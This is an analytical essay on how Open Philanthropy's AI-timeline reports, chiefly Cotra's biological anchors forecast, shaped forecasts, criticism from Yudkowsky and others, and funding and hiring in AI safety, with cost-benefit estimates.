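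The thresholds in the table don't include a takeoff that starts at 20% of cognitive tasks or a weighting of tasks by wages, which are two of the distinctive features of Davidson's model. Copying is easiest to detect when a later text repeats such features. The thresholds refer instead to a company's own staff and to the pace of recent models, which its managers can observe directly. A draft that names Davidson, or a statement from someone who wrote a threshold, could still show that he influenced it. Without either, the thresholds don't count even as a mention of his work.

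### People who changed employers

Some of Open Philanthropy's forecasters later went to work for these organisations. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Carlsmith left the foundation for Anthropic that year, and Cotra left for METR.

Anthropic already had a threshold when it revised its policy in October 2024, so none of the three can have introduced it as an employee. They could have influenced it earlier as outsiders, or helped to revise it later. Karnofsky had an even earlier connection to the industry through OpenAI. He sat on its board from 2017 to 2021, after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, but Cotra's report did not exist for most of that time.

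Anything Karnofsky said to OpenAI's other directors in 2018 came from his own views and those of his advisers. Any influence Carlsmith has at Anthropic is harder to separate from his 2021 report. Writing it helped him develop the argument that AI might seek power, and may have helped him get his job there. If he persuades a colleague of that argument, the report could have contributed even if the colleague never reads it.

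By the time Cotra left Open Philanthropy, she no longer held the report's view. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s, about two decades before the report's median for transformative AI. Some people in the technology industry expected AGI even sooner. She had sat on a panel of about ten investors and technologists at a New York conference, and seven or eight of them thought AGI more likely than not by 2030. Most of the panel also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she questioned this, some switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

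The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that theoretical arguments didn't seem to have changed people's minds about how much AI will speed up the economy. Cotra replied that it would be useful to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. She cited a METR experiment in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, a result she didn't expect to last.

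## Did a median date around 2050 persuade people of the wrong thing?

If Cotra's newer forecast of the early 2030s is right, anyone who still plans around her original median expects very powerful AI to arrive perhaps two decades later than it will. How much harm this did depends on what people would have believed otherwise. Accepting 2050 meant expecting such AI sooner for readers who had thought it would never arrive, but later for those who had already expected it by 2035.

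### Yudkowsky's case against the method

In December 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the biological anchors report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written as a dialogue with earlier forecasters and an imaginary Open Philanthropy. He began with Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected human-level AI when supercomputers reached that speed, in about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

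Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. He thought ignorance of even one of these was enough to ruin the forecast. Anyone can graph the first, but nobody had a good measure of the second, and the third was almost entirely unknown.

Cotra had tried to estimate the third from biology. Yudkowsky thought this couldn't work, because AI would use computation so differently from a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation seemed more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

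Yudkowsky also thought such estimates were predictably too high. Researchers look for methods that need less computation and seldom lose the ones they have, so the amount needed to reach AGI by the most efficient known method keeps falling. Cotra had allowed for this by halving the requirement every two to three years. When Yudkowsky applied the same rate to the past, it implied that the techniques of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers, so he doubted that extra computation could have compensated for the weaker techniques.

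The imaginary Open Philanthropy replies, with good reason, that Cotra's estimate is a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI. She described one route to it and estimated when somebody could afford that route, and by then developers should have taken it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that the route might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to her requirements, with the same design and training, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

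But if the route might fail, AI could also arrive well after 2050, so the estimate is no longer predictably too late. Yudkowsky conceded that this was partly fair and split his claim in two. He argued that the biological estimate gave very little information about the date and, separately, that his own view of AI made 2050 look too late. The second claim is a rival forecast and doesn't follow from any flaw in Cotra's method.

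The essay also cites the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 fit this pattern, and Yudkowsky suspected that 30 years simply sounds reasonable. He thought a long report with several methods and a frank list of weaknesses would probably give the number more authority than it deserved. He wanted people to plan for at most two years of warning.

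Karnofsky replied that the report had not led everyone to the same forecast. His own median was about 40 years away, while several people he knew had read the same analysis and expected transformative AI within 15 years. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Most people at the time thought it was nowhere near, he argued, so Moravec will have been much closer than they were if it arrives in the first half of this century.

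### The sinking ship

Four years later, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky described the harm he thought the forecast had done. He asked readers to imagine their ship has hit an iceberg and they are shouting at everyone to get to the lifeboats. Just as a few passengers start to listen, a man in a much more expensive suit stands up. He says that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance the ship could sink as early as next week, and a 25% chance that this would cause real harm, such as passengers having to swim to their destination.

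Yudkowsky was unmoved when people pointed out that Open Philanthropy had always given early dates some probability. He thought statements like "10% by 2036" were part of the damage, because they let people acknowledge the danger and still have a respectable reason not to act.

Yudkowsky accepted that the man in the suit might be excused if he also called for preparations in case the ship sank early. But he said this depended on what would have happened without the man, and he wasn't sure the passengers would have done even less. He thought ChatGPT finally got people to pay attention, and that from then on the foundation's views did much more harm than good. Shlegeris replied that for the comparison to fit Open Philanthropy, the man would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

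The timing of later forecasts weakens Yudkowsky's point about ChatGPT. Cotra had already moved her median to about 2040 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and two months later Davidson published a model with a median of 2043. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who had worked on the model said Davidson's report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release. Any harm after ChatGPT would have had to come from people who remembered the 2020 forecast and missed the later ones.

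Yudkowsky named nobody who had begun to act on the danger and then stopped. The closest thing to an example is a 2022 online post whose author called for action on short timelines, met objections, and retracted it about a month before ChatGPT came out. Three years later, one reader concluded that the post had been right and that effective altruists would plausibly have done better to campaign openly about AI risk. Another agreed about the timelines but complained that nobody had proposed a concrete action. It is unknown whether the people who objected in 2022 were relying on Cotra's date.

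### What readers believed beforehand

Compared with other forecasts of the period, 2052 was neither especially early nor especially late. Epoch AI put several of them side by side.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 |
| Model based on copying a human brain in software | 25% | 2064 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 40% | 2059 |
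| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | 60% | 2043 |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 60% | 2040 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 |

Readers who trusted the researchers' survey or Davidson's earlier model would have expected AI sooner after adopting Cotra's date, while regular Metaculus users would have expected it later. Most of the public had no date in mind. One defender in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that many effective altruists also expected AI later than Cotra did in 2020, and that Cotra had argued against leaving much probability for the years after 2100. Cotra noted in her footnotes that some respected advisers expected AI sooner.

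But some of the people most concerned about AI started from much earlier dates. In 2017, someone who appears to be Toby Ord ran an exercise with eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who wrote down their forecasts without seeing one another's. Their medians for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight would have had to move their medians later to agree with Cotra, most of them by at least 15 years. There is no record of whether any of them did.

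One forecaster wrote in 2022 that they had started roughly from the distribution in Cotra's report, added some uncertainty, and then moved their estimate later because data and training environments might be a bottleneck. They had since come back to about 2050, partly because AI had improved so quickly on a mathematics benchmark and partly because of Kokotajlo's arguments.

### Karnofsky's bounds

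Karnofsky thought that people who argued over the median were misusing the model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He didn't expect anyone to build transformative AI in one enormous training run, and he thought obstacles other than computation would probably matter. The model was still useful for showing which beliefs were hard to defend. To the probabilities from his blog series he attached the ranges he could sympathise with:

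- By 2036: at least 10%, and anything up to 50%.
- By 2060: 50%, with a range of 25% to 75%.
- By 2100: two thirds, with a range of one third to 90%.

The lower limits were aimed at people who dismissed the subject. The model implied that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that anyone thought necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Anyone who still gave transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then would need an unusual reason. This argument is stronger than the case for any particular median because it holds even if the anchors contain large errors.

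But Karnofsky also set upper limits, which ruled out early forecasts. Kokotajlo's 2021 median of 2032 implies a chance of more than 50% by 2036, which Karnofsky said he would have little sympathy for. Karnofsky also deliberately made his own forecast somewhat later. On most topics, he would translate "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" into a 60–65% chance. For AI by 2060, he lowered this to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof, so readers who adopted his 50% also adopted his caution, along with the model's results.

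He later told Yudkowsky that people with independent reasons to expect AI soon didn't need to change their minds because of the report. It would have been useful to include this caveat beside the original charts.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra published her new dates in August 2022, less than two years after the draft. She raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, put the median at about 2040, and gave a 60% chance by 2050.

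Cotra's largest change was to lower the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since those systems could quickly learn to do the rest. This also shortened the training horizon, because a system that mostly writes code and runs experiments would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does.

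Some evidence pointed toward a later date. DeepMind had found that models of a given size are best trained on more data than Cotra had assumed, and language models had produced fewer commercial products than she expected. She said that the changes came mostly from further thinking and conversations, and less from events in the world. That helps Yudkowsky's case a little, because it suggests that a different analyst could have arrived at a median of 2040 in 2020.

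The hypothetical donor who thinks early AI makes her grant ten times as valuable shows what the revision was worth. With a 15% chance of AI by 2036, the grant's expected value was 1.5 + 0.85 = 2.35. With 35%, it is

0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 1 = 4.15

or about 77% more. She would have funded preparations for early AI under either forecast, so the late date would not have led her to the wrong kind of project. It could have led her to give AI safety too small a share of her money, which is a more plausible kind of harm than the one in Yudkowsky's story.

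### Did the framework survive?

In a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander praised Cotra's reasoning but criticized her date. As she assumed, progress since 2020 has come mainly from more computation and from algorithms that use it better. The only badly wrong input was her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. He concluded that a forecaster can do almost everything right and still get a bad result because of one wrong number.

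Alexander thought Yudkowsky was partly right. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but he had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so AI would arrive early in either case. Alexander considered that reasoning basically sound. He also faulted Cotra's model for giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn had traced this partly to her mistake of using single values instead of ranges for trends such as algorithmic progress.

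A LessWrong writer replied that Alexander had been too easy on the report. Since 2024, AI systems have become much better by spending more computation on reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The writer thought this was the kind of change that Yudkowsky had predicted and that a model of training computation would leave out.

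The writer also objected to Alexander's point that the silliest anchors cancel out. In the writer's analogy, an economist forecasts 2.5% growth, with a low case in which Christ returns and ends all work and a high case in which aliens hand over their technology. Dropping both cases leaves the forecast at 2.5%, but the prime minister would be right to question the rest of the economist's work. Likewise, the writer thought that anyone willing to count the computation of nematodes should not be trusted with the middle anchors.

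One reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't scale it up as far as they scaled training. Alexander was more convincing about paradigms, since the best systems are still built on language models trained with ever more computation. The objection about the economist is stronger. Cotra got her middle anchor by multiplying a guess about the brain by a guess about feedback times, and if it turns out to be roughly right, nobody will know how much of that was luck.

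The writer concluded that Yudkowsky had forecast much better than Cotra and that her report had probably made effective altruists' policies worse, but gave no example of such a policy. It is also too early to settle who forecast better. Yudkowsky avoided naming a year, though Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that he had bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, on AI ending the world by 2030. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* took this and a later tweet to mean a median of 2028 to 2030. The commenter guessed that Cotra's equivalent median in 2020, for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone, would have been about 2056. They put a 55% chance on such AI by 2037, and so judged Yudkowsky only mildly ahead. Yudkowsky replied that he had told Cotra neither of them knew, and that he called her dates too late only because people insist on being told which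 direction an error is in.

Several prominent people in AI safety have forecast AGI for about 2027. The same commenter argued that if those forecasts turn out to be much too early, Cotra's report will deserve some credit for giving a later date. Critics of the 2050 date seldom consider this.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters still disagree by more than 20 years, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project tracks the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. In its November 2026 update, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Every author now expects AI that can replace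 the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a much broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Who | What AI would do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Speed up economic growth about tenfold | About 2050 |
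| Cotra, 2022 | Automate most AI research, with the same effect soon after | About 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace the best AI researchers | 2027 |
| Median expert, June 2026 | Beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| Median superforecaster, June 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |

The panel's dates assume that it happens this century. The median superforecaster gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of it happening by 2047 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A date around 2050 was, if anything, a little early by the panel's forecasts.

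The panel expected AI to keep improving before then. Its median expert thought AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. They evidently expected a long gap between good software engineering and mastery of every office job. Mastering every job is a very demanding milestone because a single profession that AI is slow to learn is enough to delay it.

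The AI Futures Project follows AI development more closely than most superforecasters do, and the estimates of spending that superforecasters made in 2022 were far too low. These are reasons to lean towards the earlier dates, but they don't settle how long the economy will take to change once AI can do AI research. Cotra's definition of transformative AI was about that economic change.

### The worry about speeding AI up

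Some people thought publicising early dates was more dangerous. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 whose speakers kept their short timelines confidential because AI's importance might attract people who ignored its danger.

The account comes from one anonymous listener seven years after the talk, which took place before any of the reports came out. But if other insiders were equally discreet, the public was hearing later dates than some insiders believed, and readers had no way to correct for that.

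Yudkowsky has shown similar discretion. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he used one AI training technique as an example, and added that he would not have mentioned it if he had thought it promising. Yet his remedy for the 2050 median is the opposite of the speakers' remedy for publicity. An earlier headline date might have led more people to prepare for the danger, but it would also have led investors to expect large profits sooner.

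There is little sign that the reports drew anybody into building AI. Long before Cotra's report, the leaders of DeepMind and Anthropic already expected powerful AI soon. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. A median of 2050 would also do little to persuade an investor who wants a return within ten years. Davidson's 2021 report, on the possibility of tenfold faster growth, would be more persuasive, but no founder or investor is known to have cited it as a reason for building or funding AI.

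Mechanize, the company that former Epoch staff started to help automate work, comes closest to what the speakers feared, because its founders accepted that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. When people on the EA Forum criticized the company, a commenter explained that the founders expected explosive growth to bring abundance and didn't find the case for AI risk strong.

But they reached that position as professional researchers with years of data, and the reports were a small part of what they knew. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community had no single text or standard argument for them to answer. If they had built their company on Cotra's or Davidson's work, they would probably have mentioned it there. Mechanize is better evidence that Open Philanthropy's grants, such as those to Epoch, can help train people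 who go on to speed up AI.

### How to find out which way readers moved

To measure the report's effect, a researcher would need forecasts that the same people made before and after September 2020, and would have to know who had read it. Comparing readers' dates before and after is not enough. GPT-3 came out that summer and may have moved everybody earlier. People who give an extreme answer once also tend to give a less extreme one the next time, whatever they have read. The fair comparison is

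effect = change among readers − change among similar people who didn't read it

The numbers in this example are invented. Among people who started with a median of 2080, readers move to 2060 and the others to 2077, so the effect is −20 − (−3) = −17 years. Among people who started at 2033, readers move to 2041 and the others to 2034, an effect of 8 − 1 = +7 years. If 90 of every 100 readers started late, the average effect is

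0.9 × (−17) + 0.1 × 7 ≈ −15 years

On average, the report has moved its readers' expected date for AI 15 years earlier. But for the ten readers who were most ready to act, it has moved the date seven years later, which is the error Yudkowsky complains about. Each side of the 2025 argument could therefore be right about a different group of readers.

A researcher could match the dated predictions on forecasting sites such as Metaculus with a short survey of what the sites' users had read. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that tracking individuals is practical. It follows named people's public forecasts, which moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. The data start too late to cover the original report and don't record what anyone had read. But they show that opinion can reverse within a year, so a survey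 that asked people in 2026 to remember what they believed in 2020 would be nearly worthless.

Cotra is one of the few people whose forecast is on record from both before and after the research, and hers moved later.

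## How much money and talent could this influence have added?

No one has surveyed donors about how much less they would have given if Cotra and Davidson had published nothing. The reports can't have added more money than other donors gave to the field, or more people than joined it, so those totals set rough upper limits. An estimate also requires knowing how many of those donors and recruits used the reports, and how much the reports changed their decisions.

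### Spending on AI safety

Spending on AI safety was rising quickly before the reports came out. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put it at about $9 million and dated the field's rapid growth from the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated spending in 2019 at about $40 million, but described its figures as extremely rough.

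Open Philanthropy supplied most of that money. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of 107 grants, fitted a straight line to the foundation's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year, although the totals for individual years are far from it. The foundation committed $351 million in 2025, compared with the $105 million given by extending the line and the $70 million that Metaculus users expected.

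A report from 2020 is a poor explanation for a jump in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the programme attributes their own shorter timelines largely to rapid progress in AI, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the technology. The post also mentions the money that new donors may soon bring, but it does not name Cotra's report or Davidson's.

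Two sources cover most of the other donors. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, adds up grants by the largest funds. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026, and many of its entries are best guesses.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Everyone else | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $40M for both together | – | Spending linked to effective altruism |
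| 2020–21 | $50–60M a year | No usable total | The straight line fitted to public grants |
| 2022 | – | At least $32M | The Future Fund's AI grants, February to August |
| 2023 | $46M | About $34M | Public grants; the others are only the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $64M or $168M | About $48M | Public grants, or the foundation's own total |
| 2025 | $351M or $400M | About $154M | The foundation's own total, or the bulletin's estimate |
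| 2026 | Over $1B | About $790M | Expected giving |

The foundation's own total for 2024 is more than two and a half times the figure from its public grants. One reason is that its public database is incomplete. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* reported that the database might be missing up to half of the foundation's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Another reason is that the foundation counts commitments, some of which cover several years. Coefficient Giving describes a $68 million grant to Epoch over three years, while the October 2026 payment on Epoch's own list is almost exactly a third of that.

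Estimates of the whole field's funding in 2024 differ even more. The *overview* gives a total of $111 million. But Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal to donors put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion a year, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, at least four times the *overview*'s total.

Benjamin Todd's estimate falls between the two. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures. If so, everyone else gave less than the foundation's $168 million. The *overview*'s figure of $48 million for everyone else probably understates what private donors gave. It leaves out Longview, although it includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and about $10 million from OpenAI.

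Some of the money in the "everyone else" column also came from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund gave out $6.7 million across all its causes in 2023 and received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source of many of its 2026 grants. The table omits the largest single gift of the period, a 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute of cryptocurrency then worth $665 million. A commenter on the *overview* assumed the institute could get about $300 million for it.

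The expected total for 2026 depends mainly on two organisations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Longview will contribute $350 million, double its first-half figure, and that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will contribute $250 million. The bulletin also notes that the other big funders have been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the field, so the reports can't have created many large donors by then.

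### People working in the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. There is no comparable count for 2019, but extending the analysis's growth rate for technical researchers, about 21% a year, back to 2019 gives roughly 200.

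Its list of technical organisations gives some idea of when the growth happened. Of the roughly 650 people listed, about 130 work at organisations that started before 2020, 270 at those that started between 2020 and 2022, and 240 at those that started in 2023 or later. Most of the growth therefore came after Cotra's report, but more than a third of the people work at organisations that also started after ChatGPT's release.

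The list overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another reader objected that many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation, and expected such omissions to outweigh the overcounting. The analysis also includes government-paid staff, such as 75 at the UK AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office.

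### How much money the reports could have added

The basic calculation is:

added money = spending by other donors × share whose decision-makers used the reports × share of their giving that the reports caused

The first input has the best evidence. The "everyone else" column totals about $270 million for 2022 to 2025. The low case uses $250 million, to remove some of the money that came from Open Philanthropy. The middle case uses $300 million, to allow for missing donors. The high case uses $450 million, which roughly fits Todd's upper limit for 2024.

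The second input is the share of the money that came from donors who used the reports, and some evidence supports the low estimate. Beckstead said that he used several of the reports, and his Future Fund accounts for about a tenth of the money. Founders Pledge borrowed from Carlsmith, but most other donors have not said what they read. The assumed share is 30% in the middle case and 60% in the high case.

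No source measures the third input, the share of these donors' giving that would not have happened without the reports. If donors who read the reports raised their yearly giving from $10 million to $15 million, while similar donors who didn't read them went from $10 million to $13.5 million, the reports would have caused $1.5 million of the readers' $15 million, or 10%. The middle case uses 10%, the low case 2% and the high case 40%.

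Two events in November 2022 make before-and-after comparisons especially misleading. ChatGPT's release drew donors and recruits to AI safety whether or not they had read a forecast, so a simple comparison would give the reports too much credit. FTX's collapse removed a large donor who had used the reports, so the comparison could also hide real influence.

Some of the added money would have come later anyway. If a report persuades a donor to start giving in 2022 instead of 2024, she has given for four years by the end of 2025, but only two of those years are extra. The low case therefore counts only half of the added money as extra, the middle case two thirds and the high case 80%. However, Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to organisations than the same amount in two years, because they need time to hire and expand.

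| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors' spending, 2022–25 | $250M | $300M | $450M | Mostly evidence |
| Share whose decision-makers used the reports | 10% | 30% | 60% | Evidence for the low case, otherwise assumption |
| Share of their giving that the reports caused | 2% | 10% | 40% | Assumption |
| Share that would not have come later anyway | 50% | 67% | 80% | Assumption |
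| **Added money** | **$0.25M** | **$6M** | **$86M** | |

The middle case is 2% of what other donors gave. The high case is almost 350 times the low one, mainly because of the third input. With the other inputs at their middle values, changing the third moves the result from $1.2 million to $24 million. Changing the share of donors who used the reports moves it from $2 million to $12 million, and changing total spending moves it only from $5 million to $9 million. Better grant databases would therefore narrow the estimate only slightly, while interviews with a few large donors about what they had planned to give, backed by dated budgets, would narrow it much more.

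The reports could also have reduced giving, since Cotra's forecast date was later than some donors expected. If the reports reduced their users' giving by 5% on balance, the middle case would become a loss of about $3 million.

Applying the middle case's percentages to the $790 million expected in 2026 would add another $16 million. That estimate is probably too high, because donors can now judge AI's dangers from tests of real systems, and the OpenAI Foundation would have known AI mattered without Cotra's work.

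### How many people they could have added

The same method gives estimates for people. The low case is about 700, the growth in the workforce between 2022 and 2025. The middle case adds 100 for growth between late 2020 and 2022, and the high case allows for a large undercount.

The low estimate for the share of recruits who used the reports is 1.5%, the share of respondents in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey who named Karnofsky's blog as a main influence. The middle estimate is 5%, to allow for people who learned of the forecasts through a podcast or a friend and named that source instead.

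| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined | 700 | 800 | 1,500 | Evidence for the low case, otherwise partly assumption |
| Share who used the reports, directly or through others | 1.5% | 5% | 20% | Evidence for the low case, otherwise assumption |
| Chance that a user joined because of them | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumption |
| Share who would not have joined later anyway | 50% | 67% | 80% | Assumption |
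| **Added people** | **0.5** | **7** | **120** | |

The second input affects this estimate most. Changing it alone moves the middle result from 2 people to 27, a wide range because nobody knows how many recruits absorbed the forecasts without reading them. The estimate also counts everyone equally, although one person who starts an organisation may matter more than 20 who join one.

Converting these people into dollars and adding them to the money would be a mistake. Suppose a report persuades a physicist to join a research group that Open Philanthropy funds, and employing the physicist costs $300,000 a year in total. The field has gained one person but no money, because the salary comes from an existing budget. If a new donor pays the salary, the $300,000 and the physicist's work are still one contribution, and adding them would count it twice.

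The physicist's contribution also depends on what the foundation would have done with her salary. If money is short, she may take a place that another researcher would have filled. But in 2021 good applicants were scarce, and the money might have stayed unspent for years. In that case, almost all of her work is additional. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that there were still more promising projects than people to work on them, which makes seven extra people more valuable than their salaries suggest.

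### Testing two cases

The assumptions are easier to judge against particular decisions. One way to do this is process tracing, which tests a causal explanation by looking for the evidence that should exist if it is true. If a report changed a decision, the change should come after the report, the decision-maker might cite the report, and similar people who had not read it should have acted differently.

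Some of these traces are better evidence than others. The report can't have influenced a decision made before it was published. A later decision is only weak evidence of influence, because many other things also happened after publication. It is stronger evidence if the decision-maker names the report, unless they want money from its publisher. The comparison with other people is the most useful test, but also the hardest to carry out.

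Epoch is one of the strongest cases of this influence. Its founders started it after Cotra's report and drew openly on her work and Davidson's. They were also seeking Open Philanthropy's money, so they may have credited this work partly out of tact. But Epoch also wrote a detailed guide to one model and coded another, which took far more effort than a polite citation.

AI Impacts had been studying the arrival of advanced AI since 2014, so people were willing to start such a group without Cotra's report. But it stayed small. According to the field growth analysis, it had three people in 2025, while Epoch had 25. The reports might explain part of that difference, but so might Epoch's work on data and Open Philanthropy's much larger grants to Epoch.

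Suppose there was a 70% chance that something like Epoch would have grown to the same size without the reports. Their expected contribution is then

25 × 0.3 = 7.5 people

which is slightly more than the whole middle case. One organisation could therefore account for most of the talent that the reports added. It would add nothing to the money from other donors as long as Open Philanthropy paid. Anyone who counts Epoch as a gain for AI safety should also subtract the staff who left to start Mechanize.

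Tallinn's donations are a weak case, although a chart of yearly totals might make them look like a strong one. As Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, explained, he gave $51 million in 2024, at the end of a five-year pledge that he had made in 2020. The pledge set his minimum for 2024 at 20,000 times the year's lowest price of Ether, a cryptocurrency:

20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million

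If Ether had fallen to $1,050, the minimum would have been $21 million, whatever anyone was forecasting about AI.

The timing doesn't fit the story either, because Tallinn had been funding AI safety for years before Cotra's report. He doesn't name the report in his overview, and there is no evidence of whether he had read it, so he can't be compared with similar donors who hadn't. A forecast could have influenced the $9 million he gave above the minimum, or his choice of grantees, but there is no evidence that it did. The estimate should therefore treat most of his money as giving that the reports did not change.

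### What the reports cost

Open Philanthropy has not published the cost of the reports, but staff time was probably most of it. Cotra spent more than two years on hers. Davidson wrote three and Carlsmith two, so eight years of work in total is a reasonable guess. The *overview* suggests that an employee costs an organisation about twice their salary. With an assumed salary of $125,000, the reports cost

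8 × $250,000 = $2 million

or somewhere between $1 million and $3 million if the work took between four and twelve years. At the same rate, the $188,558 that Open Philanthropy paid Epoch for similar research would buy about nine months of one researcher's time.

In the middle case, the reports brought in three times as much money as they cost. In the low case they brought in an eighth of their cost, and in the high case about 43 times. To recover their cost with the other inputs at their middle values, the reports needed to cause only 3.3% of the giving by donors who used them. Some of the money added to AI safety would otherwise have gone to global health or other causes, so the comparison should also count the loss to those causes.

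The foundation also needed much of this research for its own decisions, so only part of the $2 million was spent on reaching other people. Cotra's rewrite for outsiders and Davidson's extra year on his model together took less than two years of work and cost a little over $400,000, and some of that work also improved the forecasts. The $6 million in the middle case is about 14 times that cost.
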